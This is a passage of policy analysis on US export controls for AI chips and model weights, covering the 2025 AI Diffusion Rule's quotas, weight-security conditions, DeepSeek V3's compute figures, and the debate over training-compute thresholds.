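Supervising rentals also has limits, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge. Providers cannot currently check what data a model is training on, or whether the developer has run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. A customer might also disguise a training run as something else, or split it between two providers so that each sees only part of the work. This is one reason why verifying customers' identities matters as much as measuring their computing use. Many of the largest providers and AI developers belong to the same company or are close partners, which creates a conflict of interest.

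Privacy is the most natural objection. Companies put confidential work on rented computers and may not want the provider to study it on a government's behalf. Heim and colleagues reply that the most useful facts, the type of work and the amount of computing power, can be learned without looking at the content. This is a good answer for billing records but a weaker one for the more detailed checks governments might ask for, which would need either access to confidential material or new techniques that let a customer prove a fact about its work without revealing the rest. Those techniques needed further research.

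The commercial objection is that customers will go elsewhere. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, particularly to foreign governments, which have reason not to want their computing reported to Washington. They expect only a limited effect on competition, because their scheme would cover only workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That reasoning does not apply to the January 2024 draft, which includes identity checks on small customers. The *Toaster* article adds that cloud companies in Southeast Asia want to serve China, the region's largest customer, and would consider buying chips from the Chinese company Huawei if that let them do so. Under strict rules on American chips, the United States could therefore lose both the sale and the chance to attach conditions to it.

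For these reasons, Heim and colleagues say that their scheme depends on other countries adopting it, since AI developers could otherwise move to where oversight was weakest. In 2024 the United States could impose legal duties directly on American data-center owners, but it could influence a Malaysian owner only by controlling the sale of the chips or persuading Malaysia to impose similar duties.

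## January 2025: country quotas and the first control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It sought to influence foreign data-center owners by requiring a licence for most exports of advanced AI chips, so a Malaysian owner's supply would depend on conditions set by the US government. It also offered governments such as Malaysia's a larger supply if they promised to protect the chips. The rule gave companies 120 days to comply with most of its requirements and a year to meet the strictest security standards.

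BIS had spent the previous year studying what would happen if the most advanced models, or the means to train them, spread around the world. It concluded that sending them abroad raised the risk of theft, even if the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country. But it thought foreign companies would find valuable uses that American ones would miss, and that American developers might need large data centers abroad to serve their customers. BIS therefore tried to influence where the largest clusters of chips and the most advanced weights were kept, while leaving people abroad free to use the models online.

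The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave a more commercial reason. It said that the United States should not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". Some of the rule's limits make sense only given this commercial aim.

### Three groups of countries

Before the rule, a seller could ship H100s to most customers in Malaysia or Poland without a licence. The rule changed this by requiring a licence for such chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the country.

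BIS treated 18 places besides the United States as trusted: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. It said their governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and that companies there would be encouraged to use AI in ways that served shared security interests.

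A company located and headquartered in a trusted country could buy any number of chips without a licence. It had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips on to companies from outside the trusted group or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send BIS the certificate once the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

For China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and for Macau, BIS changed nothing. It continued to presume that it would refuse a licence.

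Every other country, including India, Brazil, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, was subject to quotas. The quotas also applied to companies headquartered in these countries, so a Malaysian company could not avoid them by building its data center in Germany.

### The quotas in H100s

The smallest quota allowed exports without a licence. Each buyer in a quota country could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, from all its suppliers combined. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. The buyer certified that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, around 200 H100s.

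A buyer who wanted more had to apply for a licence, which counted toward its country's allocation. Each quota country had a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. BIS would presume approval until the country had used up its allocation and would then refuse further applications. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. Applicants had to attach a real purchase order, and their licences would generally last only one year. Both conditions made it harder to reserve part of a country's allocation without buying anything.

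A government could up to double its country's allocation, to about 99,800 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The list of countries that had done so was empty when the rule was published. A company that wanted more than the allocation could name the foreign officials the United States should approach.

The table converts the main limits at 15,832 TPP per H100. "Nationally approved" companies were data-center owners that BIS had vetted for one country.

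| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 together | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same with government assurances, at most | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| Nationally approved company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
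| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The TPP limits convert to nearly round numbers of H100s, so BIS probably chose the number of H100s first and then converted it to TPP. Because the limits are in TPP, a newer chip that was twice as fast would use up twice as much of a quota.

The allowance was generous compared with the country allocation. Ten separately owned buyers in Malaysia that each took the full allowance for three years could receive about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than Malaysia's whole allocation. These purchases apparently would not have counted against that allocation, because BIS planned to count only the chips it had licensed. But the chips would have been spread among ten owners, and BIS was worried about large clusters. At 40 percent of peak speed, one buyer's yearly allowance of 1,700 H100s would need almost five years to complete 10²⁶ operations, the level at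 which BIS began to control a model's weights. A single operator with a country's entire allocation could do it in about two months.

### Approved data-center companies

A company that wanted to build large data centers in quota countries could apply to become a "validated end user". BIS had opened this status to data centers in October 2024 and now split it into national and universal versions.

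A national approval covered one company in one country, up to the rising limits in the table. BIS set those limits to keep the company about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the clusters BIS expected leading developers to need. The limits were separate from the country allocation, and several companies could have approvals in the same country. The owner of the chips had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, report its stock of chips twice a year, and show that it could verify the chips were still in the country. BIS suggested timing signals between the chips and nearby secure servers, since a chip moved far away would respond more slowly.

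The universal approval was for companies headquartered in the United States or another trusted country, including the large American cloud companies. It let them build in many countries without a separate licence for each delivery, although they had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data center. BIS limited the share of their chips that they could place abroad:

- at most 25 percent of the company's total computing power outside the trusted countries;
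- at most 7 percent in any one country outside that group;
- for American companies, at most 50 percent outside the United States.

These limits are proportional to the amount of compute a company owns, so they have no fixed equivalent in H100s. An American company that owned 400,000 H100s would have to keep at least 200,000 at home. It could place up to 100,000 in quota countries, but no more than 28,000 in any one of them, so it would need at least four countries to place all 100,000.

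Approved companies also had to stop depending on advanced AI chips and certain networking equipment from companies headquartered in China. A foreign data-center company therefore gave up the option of using Huawei's chips in exchange for far more American ones.

### The control on weights

BIS controlled model weights for the first time by adding entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, where the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry covered closed-weight models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, which would take 30,000 H100s about 100 days at 40 percent of their peak speed.

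The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons for focusing on weights. A model's design is often public, or a competitor can work it out, but producing the weights takes thousands of chips and months of training. Someone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. A terrorist organisation that obtained the weights might keep the model's full abilities permanently, and one theft could lead to copies worldwide.

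BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for a model's performance, but said it would consider better measures as they appeared. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning a finished model for a particular purpose, but not data collection. BIS did not control smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers had similar models. It expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

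#### Open weights

Open-weight models were exempt, whatever their size. BIS relied on a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. The report found that open weights bring more people into AI research, including those with fewer resources, and reduce the control of a few large developers. But NTIA warned that users can remove an open model's safeguards and distribute the altered version.

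BIS decided that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks "for now". It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Translation companies had built good products on open models, and independent researchers used them to study safety.

The exemption also covered modified versions of open models if the added training stayed within a limit. The limit was the higher of 2 × 10²⁵ operations and 25 percent of the operations needed to match the best open model. If matching that model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a company could add up to 5 × 10²⁵ and keep its version private without the control applying to it.

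As with other software, a developer could therefore avoid the licence requirement by publishing its weights. Developers that earn their money by selling access have a strong reason not to publish, so the control relied partly on a commercial interest that other developers did not share.

#### The moving floor

BIS also exempted closed models whose training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced open-weight model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. If someone published a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, closed models trained with fewer operations would no longer need a licence. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model's weights if they could download a stronger model for free.

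This kept the control near the frontier without a new rule for each generation of models, but it was hard to apply. BIS noted that developers with better methods get more capability from the same number of operations. The number needed to match an open model therefore depends on whose methods officials assume. Under a narrow reading, the release of a strong open model trained with little computing power by an unusually efficient developer would barely raise the floor, even though the model would be free to everyone. BIS elsewhere described the test more simply, as whether the closed model was less powerful than the best open one. A developer could classify its own model, using guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to decide.

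### Where the weights could go

Controlled weights needed a licence for every destination, but a licence exception covered recipients headquartered in trusted countries. Those recipients could keep the weights anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau if the facility was secure enough. The regulation set a presumption of denial only for recipients headquartered elsewhere, although BIS said at one point in its explanation of the rule that it would apply the presumption to every application.

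An American company could therefore store its weights in its own secure data center in Malaysia, but it would probably not get a licence to send them to a nearby Malaysian company. Companies from the United States and other trusted countries could let their permanent employees of any nationality work with the weights without a deemed-export licence.

The required security was close to what the US government demands of cloud companies that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify it every year. The main server areas could have no windows, and the site needed either roving guards at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used. No one who had worked for the Chinese government or armed forces could have unescorted access, and former employees of Chinese companies needed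 extra checks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also regulated how fast information could leave the machines that held the weights. The company had to determine the rate each connection needed for its normal purpose, monitor the connection and keep it from exceeding that rate. If a connection could transfer all the weights out in six months or less, it had to be a narrow interface for a defined task, such as answering queries, and the company had to review it for ways to extract the model. For a one-terabyte model, the six-month threshold is about 63 kilobytes, or roughly 10,000 English words, a second. A busy commercial service would easily exceed that, so it would need the narrow interface.

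These conditions were due to apply from January 2026. They were meant to address a weakness in ordinary export licensing, in which regulators check the recipient before a transfer but do little to protect the item afterwards.

### Foreign models and rented chips

The control could also apply to a model that had never been in the United States. BIS's foreign direct product rule for weights treated a group of AI chips like a factory and the weights like its output. If a French company trained a controlled model in France on chips subject to US export law, the weights were subject to it too, even if the company finished the training on other chips.

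BIS argued that a dangerous model was just as dangerous wherever it was trained, and that foreign developers were using chips made with American technology. These were reasonable grounds for caring about foreign models, but BIS was claiming broad jurisdiction. A French company that had bought its chips legally and used only French staff and data would still have needed American permission to sell the finished weights to a company in Brazil. BIS would also have struggled to detect a private transfer between two foreign companies.

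The rule for weights also let BIS address some rented computing power. A cloud provider still needed no licence merely to rent out its chips, but BIS added a "red flag" to its guidance for providers that helped train a controlled model for a customer headquartered outside the trusted countries. BIS warned of a substantial risk that the weights would go abroad illegally and that the provider would have aided a violation. It said the provider should ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to.

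BIS gave the example of an American cloud provider that trains a model in the United States for the American subsidiary of a foreign company. The subsidiary might send the weights to its parent. Under the 2009 cloud opinion, providers did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, but a provider that now ignored where the customer's parent was headquartered would take a legal risk.

BIS went beyond a warning for buyers with special status. Approved data-center companies and trusted-country buyers that used the licence exception could not rent out chips to train controlled models for customers headquartered outside the trusted countries unless BIS agreed. BIS expressly let approved companies rent out chips for running finished models, and said it would restrict this only if it imposed equivalent limits on computers in the United States. Neither the warning nor the prohibition on rentals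 covered smaller training runs, so a Chinese company could still look for rented chips to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

### One model, followed through

Suppose a company in California trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and keeps the weights private. The weights fall under 4E091 because the training compute is above the 10²⁶ threshold and the open-weight exemption does not apply. The floor set by open-weight models does not exempt them either, because matching the best open-weight model at the time would take only 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

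The company wants to serve customers in Germany and Malaysia. Under the licence exception, it can send a copy of the weights to a German customer's secure data center in Frankfurt. It can put another copy in its own data center near Kuala Lumpur if the building meets the security conditions. If a Malaysian bank wants its own copy, the company has to apply for a licence because the bank is headquartered in a quota country, and BIS will presumably deny the application. The bank can still use the model through the company's API, because BIS imposed no new restrictions on API access.

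The results would be the same if the developer were French and had trained the model in France on Nvidia chips. If the bank had instead trained the model on rented chips in the United States, the red flag would mean the cloud provider should ask where the weights were going.

Suppose another developer publishes a model that would take 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations to match. The California model falls below the new floor, so 4E091 no longer controls its weights. The company can send the bank a copy without a licence under that entry, although the separate controls on weapons and military uses still apply. It could also send a copy on the same terms to a company in Shanghai, which could already download a better model.

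### The dispute in early 2025

Nvidia, cloud companies and the governments of quota countries all stood to lose something, and each had a different reason to object.

The quotas capped Nvidia's sales to much of the world and risked sending its customers to Huawei. BIS could reply that it had not capped sales to companies in trusted countries, that small orders needed no licence, and that approved companies had to avoid advanced Chinese chips. This reply is good while buyers have no adequate alternative, but it weakens as Chinese chips improve, because the condition on Chinese equipment binds only companies that want American approval. A customer that could not qualify for approval, and whose country had used up its allocation, would have had little reason to avoid Chinese chips.

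The worldwide licence requirement also looked burdensome. BIS estimated that the rule would add only 800 submissions to its workload, because most buyers would use an exception. But using an exception still meant collecting certificates, tracking TPP across suppliers and sending reports, and a mistake could violate export law.

Cloud companies had more at stake in where they could build, as the lobbying over projects in countries such as Malaysia showed. BIS could fairly answer that, in the quota countries, a universal approval replaced many separate licences, that it aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days, and that a growing company could place more chips abroad every year.

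The 50 percent limit is harder to defend as protection against theft, because it counted chips in Norway or Japan the same as chips in Malaysia, although BIS had already judged Norway and Japan low-risk. It makes more sense as a way to keep the industry in the United States. BIS noted that the Export Control Reform Act treats American technological leadership as part of national security, so the limit arguably had a legal basis. But a cloud company could reasonably object that the limit was industrial policy and that its data center in Norway was not helping China.

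Governments of quota countries could complain that the groups were crude. Poland belongs to both the European Union and NATO, yet it had the same status as Saudi Arabia. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the trusted list, which divided a single market where goods normally move freely. The allocations also did not vary with a country's size. India, with about a thousand times as many people as Estonia, had the same allocation of 49,900 H100s for three years.

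BIS replied that the allocation was only a starting point. A government could double it by giving assurances, and approved companies could bring in many more chips beyond it. A country with three nationally approved companies could have had the equivalent of up to 960,000 H100s by 2027, far more than its allocation. Equal allocations were also simple and predictable. The reply is less convincing on a country's standing. BIS named two general criteria for the trusted list but no procedure for Poland to apply to join. The arrangements on offer were also insecure for the foreign government, because either government could end one and BIS could then withdraw the approvals that depended on it.

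Everyone affected could also object to the timing, because BIS had issued a worldwide rule in an administration's last week without first publishing a draft for comment. The law allowed this, and BIS said it had delayed compliance so that companies could study the rule and respond. It had received 67 comments by mid-May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), published ten days after President Trump took office, argued that the concerns behind the rule would "continue to motivate Trump Administration officials" and advised companies to start preparing for the licences and exceptions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS later told its officials not to enforce the rule. BIS also said that it would issue a replacement.

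## 2025: why harm does not rise in proportion to the amount transferred

In December 2024, a few weeks before BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3 and let anyone download its weights. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed American models of that year. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the company trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. A later DeepSeek paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), notes that competitors were using clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of the field, describes R1's reasoning as comparable to that of o1, a model from the American company OpenAI.

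A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let a buyer in a quota country import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. BIS described this quantity as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models", but DeepSeek had apparently come close to those models with only a few hundred more chips.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours to train on H100s, about eleven times V3's 2.788 million, and performed no better. The paper concludes that export controls cannot completely prevent a country from developing models near the frontier.

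That is a fair conclusion, but V3 is weak evidence that limiting chips achieves nothing. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower links to other chips, and Chinese companies could buy it lawfully until BIS rewrote the controls in October 2023. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek would probably do better with 20,000 chips than it did with 2,048.

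### From chips to a training run

TPP measures a speed, while a training run is a total. To get from one to the other, divide the TPP by the bit length, which gives trillions of operations per second, and multiply by the time:

training FLOP = (aggregate TPP × 10¹² ÷ bit length) × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 in the formats that matter for AI training. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s therefore had an aggregate TPP of about 32.4 million and could perform at most 2.03 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per second.

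By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token (a piece of a word) for each parameter in use. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At peak speed, the chips would have completed 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in the reported chip-hours, so their utilisation was about 33 percent.

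Some people doubted DeepSeek's figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked them with a general formula for training costs, which predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours. This is close enough to make the reported total believable, but the check is not fully independent because DeepSeek is the only source for the amount of training data.

The table shows how long V3's 2.788 million chip-hours would take on other numbers of chips, assuming the same efficiency.

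| Chips | Where the number comes from | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 758 | Threshold of the 2026 Remote Access Rule | 153 |
| 1,700 | Diffusion Rule, yearly allowance without a licence | 68 |
| 2,048 | DeepSeek's cluster | 57 |
| 49,900 | Diffusion Rule, country allocation for 2025 to 2027 | 2.3 |

A buyer with one year's licence-free allowance had enough chips to repeat V3's final training run in a little over two months. In practice it would have needed longer, because DeepSeek's total leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek also improved V3 with training material from one of its R1 models, which a newcomer would not have had.

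BIS could also say that the allowance was working as intended. A buyer who received chips in 2025 and repeated the run would have had a model about as good as the best of mid-2024, and BIS designed the limits for approved data-center companies to keep them about a year behind. R1 is harder to reconcile with that aim, because DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 only months after its release.

The allowance also renewed every calendar year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, which created it, sets no cumulative limit. At 40 percent utilisation, a buyer who added 1,700 chips each January could reach 10²⁶ operations in about two years and seven months, instead of almost five years with the first 1,700 alone. Few developers would want to train one model for that long, but by the third year the buyer would have 5,100 chips and could complete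 a run five times the size of V3's in about 100 days.

The number format also matters. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which at peak let a chip complete twice as many operations for the same TPP. A country could therefore stay within a TPP limit while its developers doubled the operations they got from it.

### How harm depends on quantity

Harm here means the damage that a transfer is likely to do to the security of the state that controls the transfer. A foreign developer might want to train a model for one dangerous task, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. If the developer has a hundredth of the computing power needed, the resulting model cannot do the task, and doubling the computing power changes little. Close to the amount needed, every additional chip matters a great deal. Beyond that amount, the developer can already train the model, and more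 chips only make it somewhat better or finish it sooner. As computing power increases, harm therefore follows an S-shaped curve, staying nearly flat at first, then climbing steeply and then levelling off.

On the flat part of this curve, the number of chips each owner has matters more than the total. Ten owners with 205 chips each would together have as many as DeepSeek did, but each would need about 19 months to complete V3's training run. This is a good reason to limit each owner, as the Diffusion Rule's allowance did, but a poor reason to give every country the same total.

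The S-shaped curve describes training better than it describes use. Two thousand chips running a finished model can answer about twice as many questions as one thousand. The number of citizens' messages a government can read with a model therefore grows roughly in proportion to its chips, until it can read all of them.

Officials also do not know at what level of compute harm rises steeply. Suppose they think a dangerous capability could appear anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ training operations, with each tenfold range equally likely. Half of the increase in expected harm then occurs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and the other half between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. Even if actual harm jumps at a single threshold, the harm officials expect rises gradually across the range, and no point in it is obviously the right place for a limit. Different dangerous tasks also require different amounts of compute, which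 makes the rise in total expected harm more gradual still.

Transferring model weights causes no harm until a copy reaches a hostile government. That first copy makes nearly all of the harm possible, because the recipient can make more copies itself. BIS made this argument when it called the potential risks from "even one case of diversion" extreme. The recipient needs chips to run the model, so controls on chips still limit some of the damage after a theft. An army that wants ten thousand automated hackers needs a great many chips, but someone who wants instructions for a chemical weapon needs very few.

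The number of copies does matter while they are all in friendly hands, because each is another chance for a thief. If each site has an independent probability *p* of losing the weights in a year, the probability that at least one of *n* sites loses them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each site has a 1 percent risk of loss, the chance of at least one loss is 9.6 percent with ten sites and 63 percent with a hundred. Halving the risk at each of ten sites lowers the total risk about as much as closing five of them. This supports the Diffusion Rule's approach of attaching detailed security conditions to stored weights without capping the number of copies. These figures assume that the sites' risks are independent, which they may not be. If all the sites run the same flawed software, one attack could succeed everywhere.

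Harm rises more gradually with queries to a model through its developer's API. For someone seeking help with a weapon, the first few good answers are the most useful and the thousandth adds little, so harm rises early and then levels off. The exception is distillation, which uses a model's answers to train a competing model. A few hundred answers are of little use for this, but a very large collection can transfer much of the original's capability, so harm can start rising again at volumes no ordinary user would reach. Limiting the number of queries makes sense at those volumes, but at low volumes the content of the queries matters much more than their number.

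### When to limit the quantity and when to charge a price

Economists have studied a similar choice in pollution policy. Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities* comp
ares fixing the amount of an activity with fixing a price and letting firms decide how much to do, when the government does not know exactly what control will cost. The two methods give the same result if the government has perfect information. Otherwise both will miss the ideal amount, and Weitzman worked out which miss is likely to be worse.

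He wrote the formula for a desirable good, such as clean air. Restated for a harmful transfer, the expected advantage of a price over a quantity limit is

Δ = σ² × (*v* − *h*) ÷ 2*v*²

Here *v* is how quickly the value of one more unit to buyers falls as they get more of it, *h* is how quickly the harm from one more unit rises, and σ² measures the government's uncertainty about what a unit is worth to buyers. If *h* is larger than *v*, Δ is negative and the government should limit the quantity, because a price leaves the amount uncertain. If buyers want the goods more than the government thought, they will pay the charge and take too much, and where harm rises steeply, even a small excess does a lot of harm. If each extra unit does about the same harm as the one before, the government can charge that amount and let buyers sort out who needs the goods most.

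Weitzman's examples of steep curves include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. Computing power near the amount a dangerous task requires looks much like these, so his result favours a quantity limit there, but not far below or above that amount. Officials don't know where the steep part lies, which also weakens the case for a quantity limit, because the formula depends on the expected curvature and averaging over many possible locations of the steep part gives a fairly smooth slope.

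Another of Weitzman's results restores some of the case for a limit. Under a price, the goods go to whoever values them most. This works well when the users are factories, but it is a serious defect if the buyers who would pay the most are also the most dangerous, as a foreign military programme might be. Weitzman showed that this kind of correlation favours quantity limits, which buyers cannot exceed by offering more money.

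Outside supply, by contrast, weakens the case for a strict limit. If buyers could get any amount of the same good elsewhere at a fixed price, Weitzman's benefit curve would become a straight line, and a strict limit would lose its advantage. Huawei's chips do not yet give every buyer that option, but as they improve and become more plentiful, the exact number of American chips a country receives matters less.

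The formula does not work for weights because it assumes that each additional unit does at least as much harm as the last, whereas a second stolen copy adds almost no harm. Weitzman warned that, without the usual curvature, there may be no price that produces the amount the government wants. If a charge is low enough for even one hostile buyer to pay, the full harm follows, so the only sensible limit for such a buyer is zero. Weitzman's remark about mines is more useful for trusted buyers. He noted that inspectors can hardly measure how much pollution seeps from an open pit into the ground, but they can easily check whether the operator has installed the required equipment. Similarly, a government that cannot measure the risk of theft at a data center can still check for guards, alarms and restricted connections.

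Queries are the best candidate for control by price. Weitzman found that prices gain an advantage over quantity limits as the number of independent users grows, and developers already charge millions of customers by the amount they use. He also noted that the choice between prices and limits stops mattering if the authorities can adjust continually and everyone responds at once. An API comes close to that, since the developer can change a customer's limit or close the account within minutes. But a price that covers the developer's costs doesn't necessarily reflect the harm a query could do, and dangerous requests call for refusal whatever their volume, because no government would want to sell help with a nerve agent at any price.

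### What weakens a volume limit

Every limit on computing power depends on an estimate of what a given amount can achieve, and that keeps changing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that progress in hardware and software erodes such controls over time. Measuring chips in TPP accounts for most of the hardware progress but none of the software progress.

Software improvements can greatly reduce the computation needed to train a model. DeepSeek's V3 matched Llama 3.1 with an eleventh of the chip-hours, partly by activating only a small part of the model for each token and using lower-precision numbers. This compares only two models, so it does not establish a yearly rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the operations needed for a given capability fall by two-thirds every year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in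 two years, which 1,700 H100s could complete in a little over six months.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also reports that the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a buyer with a fixed number of chips would build better models each year and still fall further behind the leaders. Whether the limit is working depends on which danger the government wants to prevent. In a military contest with another great power, the gap may matter most. But a terrorist group seeking a biological weapon needs only a model that is good enough for that purpose, even if the leaders are far ahead.

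Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by giving it more computing power per use, for example by letting it reason for longer or choose the best of many answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach of setting thresholds by training compute, since a model below the threshold could perform like one above it. But the gains can run out. A model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might gain little from 100,000 times more computing power without substantial new research, although the paper also shows a case in which performance kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase.

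Additional training that uses little compute has a similar effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power of the original training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with 10²⁶, the level at which BIS began to control weights.

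These gains are a bigger problem for the control on weights than for the control on chips. Running a model for longer on each question takes up more chips, so a cap on chips also limits how many people can use it that way. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations does not count the computing power used to run the model, and one that did would have to depend on how each user ran it.

Splitting a run between data centers is another way to get under a limit that applies to each site. During ordinary training, the chips have to combine their results after every step, typically seconds apart. A full copy of V3's parameters at two bytes each is about 1.3 terabytes. In 2023, BIS floated a limit of one gigabyte per second between groups of 256 chips. Under that limit, DeepSeek's cluster would have made eight groups, and sending one full copy between two of them would take about 22 minutes. Doing that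 after every step would make the run too long to be practical. The groups could tolerate the delay if they trained separately for several hours between exchanges, but each would be working from increasingly outdated results, which can make the model worse. V3 doesn't show whether a run of its size could succeed this way, because DeepSeek used one cluster with fast internal connections.

The Diffusion Rule partly addressed this by counting all of a parent company's purchases together, wherever it put the chips. It was more vulnerable to separate companies acting together, because the licence exception did not limit how many buyers could use it. Two unrelated Malaysian firms could each have imported 1,700 H100s in the same year and rented them to the same customer, giving that customer more chips than DeepSeek had. The rule's restrictions on rented training would not have applied as long as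 the customer stayed well below 10²⁶ operations. The exception also let an owner headquartered in a trusted country count its chips against the allowance of another company operating them, so one owner could in effect use several allowances.

BIS would have foreseen some of this from the certificates and notices that exporters had to send it, but those records listed the owner of the chips, not the customers who would rent them. Someone who only wants to run a finished model does not need to join the chips together, because each small group can answer questions independently. Limits on individual owners therefore do very little to restrict that kind of use.

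### The dispute over compute thresholds

These weaknesses are part of a wider debate over whether governments should use training compute to decide which models to regulate. Heim and Koessler argue that they should, citing "scaling laws", the finding that a model's errors fall predictably as developers train it with more computing power. Larger runs tend to produce more capable models, which can do more damage. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the number without seeing confidential code. A high threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford runs that large. A developer who uses less computing power to avoid the rules will generally end up with a weaker model.

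*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) replies that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will emerge at which scale. Hooker asks whether there is any inflection point at which more compute changes a model's risks. If there isn't, the S-curve has no steep part, and there is much less reason for setting a threshold at any particular number.

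Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* also argues that export controls had already given most Chinese companies a reason to economise on computing power, and that a threshold gives everyone else another reason. Heim and Koessler regard better efficiency as the gradual progress of the field, not as evasion. V3 fits either description, because DeepSeek had good commercial reasons to save computing power and also had fewer chips than its American competitors.

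Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds by arguing that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models, so regulators should look there. This seems right, but it supports a threshold that rises as the largest models grow. Smaller models tend to acquire the same capabilities later, and a fixed threshold will miss them. A fixed threshold also covers more and more large models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and that 165 would exceed 10²⁵, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

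Hooker and her critics disagree less about export controls than their dispute suggests. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They recommend it only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and say it should not by itself determine what precautions a developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further and says compute thresholds should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead.

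The EU law mostly follows this advice. A developer that crosses 10²⁵ operations has to notify the European Commission, test the model and secure it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI similarly used 10²⁶ to trigger reports to the government. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds for such duties because a developer that has to register a harmless model loses very little.

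The Diffusion Rule used the same 10²⁶ threshold to decide which weights needed a licence. A developer could lose a sale because a harmless model was above the threshold, while a dangerous model just below it could be exported without review. BIS had reduced the first error by exempting models weaker than the best open ones, but it still relied on the threshold for more than its academic defenders had claimed it could do.

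### Testing the model instead

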